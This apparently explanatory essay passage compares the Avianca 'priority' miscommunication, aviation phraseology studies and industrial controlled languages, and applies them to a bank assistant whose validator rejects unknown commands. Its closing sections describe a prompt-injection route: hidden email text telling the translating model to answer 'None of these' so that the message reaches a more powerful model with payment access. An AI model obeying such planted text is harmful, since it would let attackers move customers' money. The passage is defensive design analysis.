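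The crew believed they were getting special treatment, and one of them said in Spanish, "They are giving us priority." After the first landing attempt failed, the captain told the first officer to say that they were in an emergency. The first officer repeated the controller's heading and added that they were running out of fuel. When the captain asked whether he had passed on the message, he said yes. A controller then proposed to take the plane about 15 miles out before turning it back, and asked if it had enough fuel for that. The first officer replied, "I guess so thank you very much," and the engines began to fail six minutes later.

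The word "priority" came from the crew's manuals. Boeing's bulletins advised crews with very little fuel to request priority handling, and Avianca's procedures also used the word. An Avianca captain testified that the airline's instructors had left Boeing's training with the impression that "priority" meant the same to controllers as "emergency". Another report of the hearings, *New Disclosure Avianca Crash* (1990), adds that the airline didn't train crews to use specific words when they were running out of fuel. Controllers would try to help with a "priority" request, but the word didn't require any particular response from them.

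The NTSB mainly blamed the crew for managing their fuel badly and not declaring an emergency in time. It also listed the lack of standard terms for low fuel as a contributing cause. It suggested, for example, defining "emergency low fuel" to mean that the tanks would be dry in 20 minutes. Better wording after the failed landing might not have saved the plane, since so little fuel remained. It would have had a much better chance of doing so in the calls at 8:44 and 8:46.

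The phraseology had a word for the crew's situation, "emergency", but the crew said "priority". A validator would have rejected "priority" and could have offered "emergency" instead, but a human listener accepted it and gave it a milder meaning. Read-back didn't help because it checks whether the pilot has understood the controller. Controllers had a duty to clarify confusing messages, but the procedure didn't require them to repeat what they had understood about the fuel.

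### How often people depart from the standard phrases

Controllers and pilots often depart from the official wording, and most of these departures are harmless. Prinzo (1996), in *An Analysis of Approach Control/Pilot Voice Communications*, divided recordings from three US approach control centres into about 12,200 elements, such as an instruction or a request. She compared each with the official wording and found at least one departure in 40% of controllers' elements and 59% of pilots'. ICAO cites a 1992 study of recordings from the cruising part of flights, in which 70% of messages that had a prescribed phrase didn't follow it.

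Pilots often repeated only part of an instruction or ran the digits of a number together. Prinzo suggests they did this to save time on a busy frequency, though an incomplete message can lead to further calls to clarify it. Pilots and controllers became wordier when they made requests or gave advice.

By contrast, an earlier study that Prinzo cites found read-back errors in fewer than 1% of clearances. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that people usually understand an imperfect phrase from its context. A strict parser would have rejected most of what these pilots said. Pilots depart from the phraseology despite their professional training, and a bank's customers won't have that training.

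Twenty years later, the US aviation authority was preparing to move some of this traffic from speech to typed messages, which are much closer to the bank's commands. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covers ten hours of recordings, in which changes of radio frequency and altitude made up 46% of controllers' transmissions. Typed messages could carry both from the start. They would prevent pilots from mishearing a number, but a controller could still send the wrong one.

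Pilots and controllers still use voice radio for messages the typed system lacks, and when that system has faults. According to a working paper at ICAO, the typed message sets sometimes can't carry the required phraseology because the equipment on board is difficult to update. Research on AI controllers has so far left out much of this problem. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) replaced speech with text limited to a fixed set of actions, and did not assess phraseology or read-back checking.

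### Three languages for manuals and factories

Caterpillar, Ford and the aerospace industry write instructions instead of speaking them, so they have time to check each sentence. The rules they chose determine what they can check.

In 1982 Caterpillar dropped Caterpillar Fundamental English, its language for service manuals, whose rules one editor could apply strictly and another hardly at all. The company tried again in the 1990s with Caterpillar Technical English, which had tens of thousands of approved terms and a program to check writers' text. The second language was used for the same kind of manual, so the first can't have failed because of its subject matter alone.

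**Simplified Technical English**, which aerospace firms use for maintenance manuals, has a dictionary that limits most general words to one meaning and one part of speech. The dictionary can't list every aircraft part, so firms can add their own technical names, and technical verbs such as "drill". This keeps the language usable as aircraft change, but it doesn't make the sentences precise enough for a program to act on. In "Clean the panel with the yellow label", a mechanic knows that the label is on the panel. A program could interpret the label as a cleaning tool, just as ACE's parser interprets the green dress as the instrument the man uses to see.

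Engineers use Ford's Standard Language only for assembly instructions, which keeps it small enough for a parser to check. An engineer whose sentence fails can usually reword it, because almost everything he needs to say there is an instruction to fetch, fit or fasten something. The language has lasted since 1990 partly because engineers can use ordinary English for the rest of the job, such as discussing in a meeting or an email whether the design is any good.

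### Narrow, or with a way out

The restricted languages that lasted either serve one narrow job or let people add terms or switch to ordinary language. Ford's language serves a narrow job, and Simplified Technical English lets writers add terms. Air traffic phraseology also serves a narrow job, but pilots and controllers still need plain English because an aircraft can develop problems that no list of phrases covers.

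Attempto Controlled English (ACE) also lets users go beyond its built-in language. Its grammar is fixed, but users can add nouns and verbs to its lexicon and put any text inside quotation marks. ACE has survived since the 1990s and can be used to write about any subject, but it is mainly a research language, and no airline or factory depends on it for daily operations.

Caterpillar's first language covered only service manuals and still failed, so a lasting language needs rules that somebody can enforce as well as a narrow job. Only a handful of cases link a narrow job to survival, and failures are hard to find because, as Kuhn remarks, most controlled languages "die silently". One can also describe almost any surviving language's job as narrow in hindsight. A designer can make the idea testable by collecting a month of real messages before release and counting how many need something the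 language lacks.

### Where should a failed request go?

The bank's customer writes "Why did that shop charge me twice?", and the validator finds no command. The bank can pass her message to a person, give her a form, or let an unrestricted model handle it.

A person can understand unforeseen requests and ask questions about them. The drawbacks are cost, waiting time and the risk that a fraudster will talk an employee into something the software would have refused. Avianca's accident suggests two further precautions. The employee should see the customer's own words, since a summary can omit the important half of a message, as the controller's telephone call did. The assistant should also tell the customer what has happened so far, for example "You are waiting for a member of staff. Your cards are not frozen." Otherwise the customer may believe, as the crew did, that help is already on its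 way.

She also needs a reliable way to reach that person. If a model classifies messages by urgency, it may put "I have a problem with my card" in the ordinary queue while a thief spends her money. A button marked "Report a stolen card" serves the same purpose as "Mayday", and she doesn't have to remember the word.

The bank could use a cheaper option, a form that asks which payment the customer is disputing, lists recent transactions and provides a box for anything else. Most of the fields accept only fixed options, and the box does little harm as long as only staff read it. If the bank later has a model sort or summarise the forms, the box becomes a route for prompt injection, so that model should not be able to move money. Forms are slow and cover only the problems the designer expected, but they record what customers wanted, which the bank can use to choose the next command to add.

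An unrestricted model answers the widest range of requests fastest, but using it as a fallback reopens the route for prompt injection that the restriction closed. The bank guaranteed that an invalid command would do nothing. If an invalid command instead goes to a model with access to payments, an attacker can reach that model by writing a command that the validator rejects. Hidden text in the builder's email could tell the translating model to answer "None of these", and the whole email would then pass to the more powerful model.

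The share of honest requests that take this route doesn't limit the risk, because an attacker can send every attack through it. Suppose 5% of honest requests go to the unrestricted model, and one injection in 100 succeeds there. The attacker then succeeds once in 100 attempts. Multiplying the two rates to get one in 2,000 would understate the risk.

The bank can let a fallback model answer flexibly without giving it any tools. The model could explain what a duplicate charge usually means, or suggest one of the four commands, which would still have to pass the validator and get the customer's approval. It shouldn't receive payment descriptions written by strangers, because even a model without tools can repeat a phishing message. Under these limits it can't investigate the customer's particular charge, so her question may still have to go to a person.

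Bank customers may also use the fallback model for everything if they find it more pleasant to talk to, including transfers that the closed language handles well. Pilots often don't use standard phrases even where they are required to, and the bank has no comparable rule for its customers. The bank can let customers talk to the model freely, provided that every action it proposes goes back through the validator.
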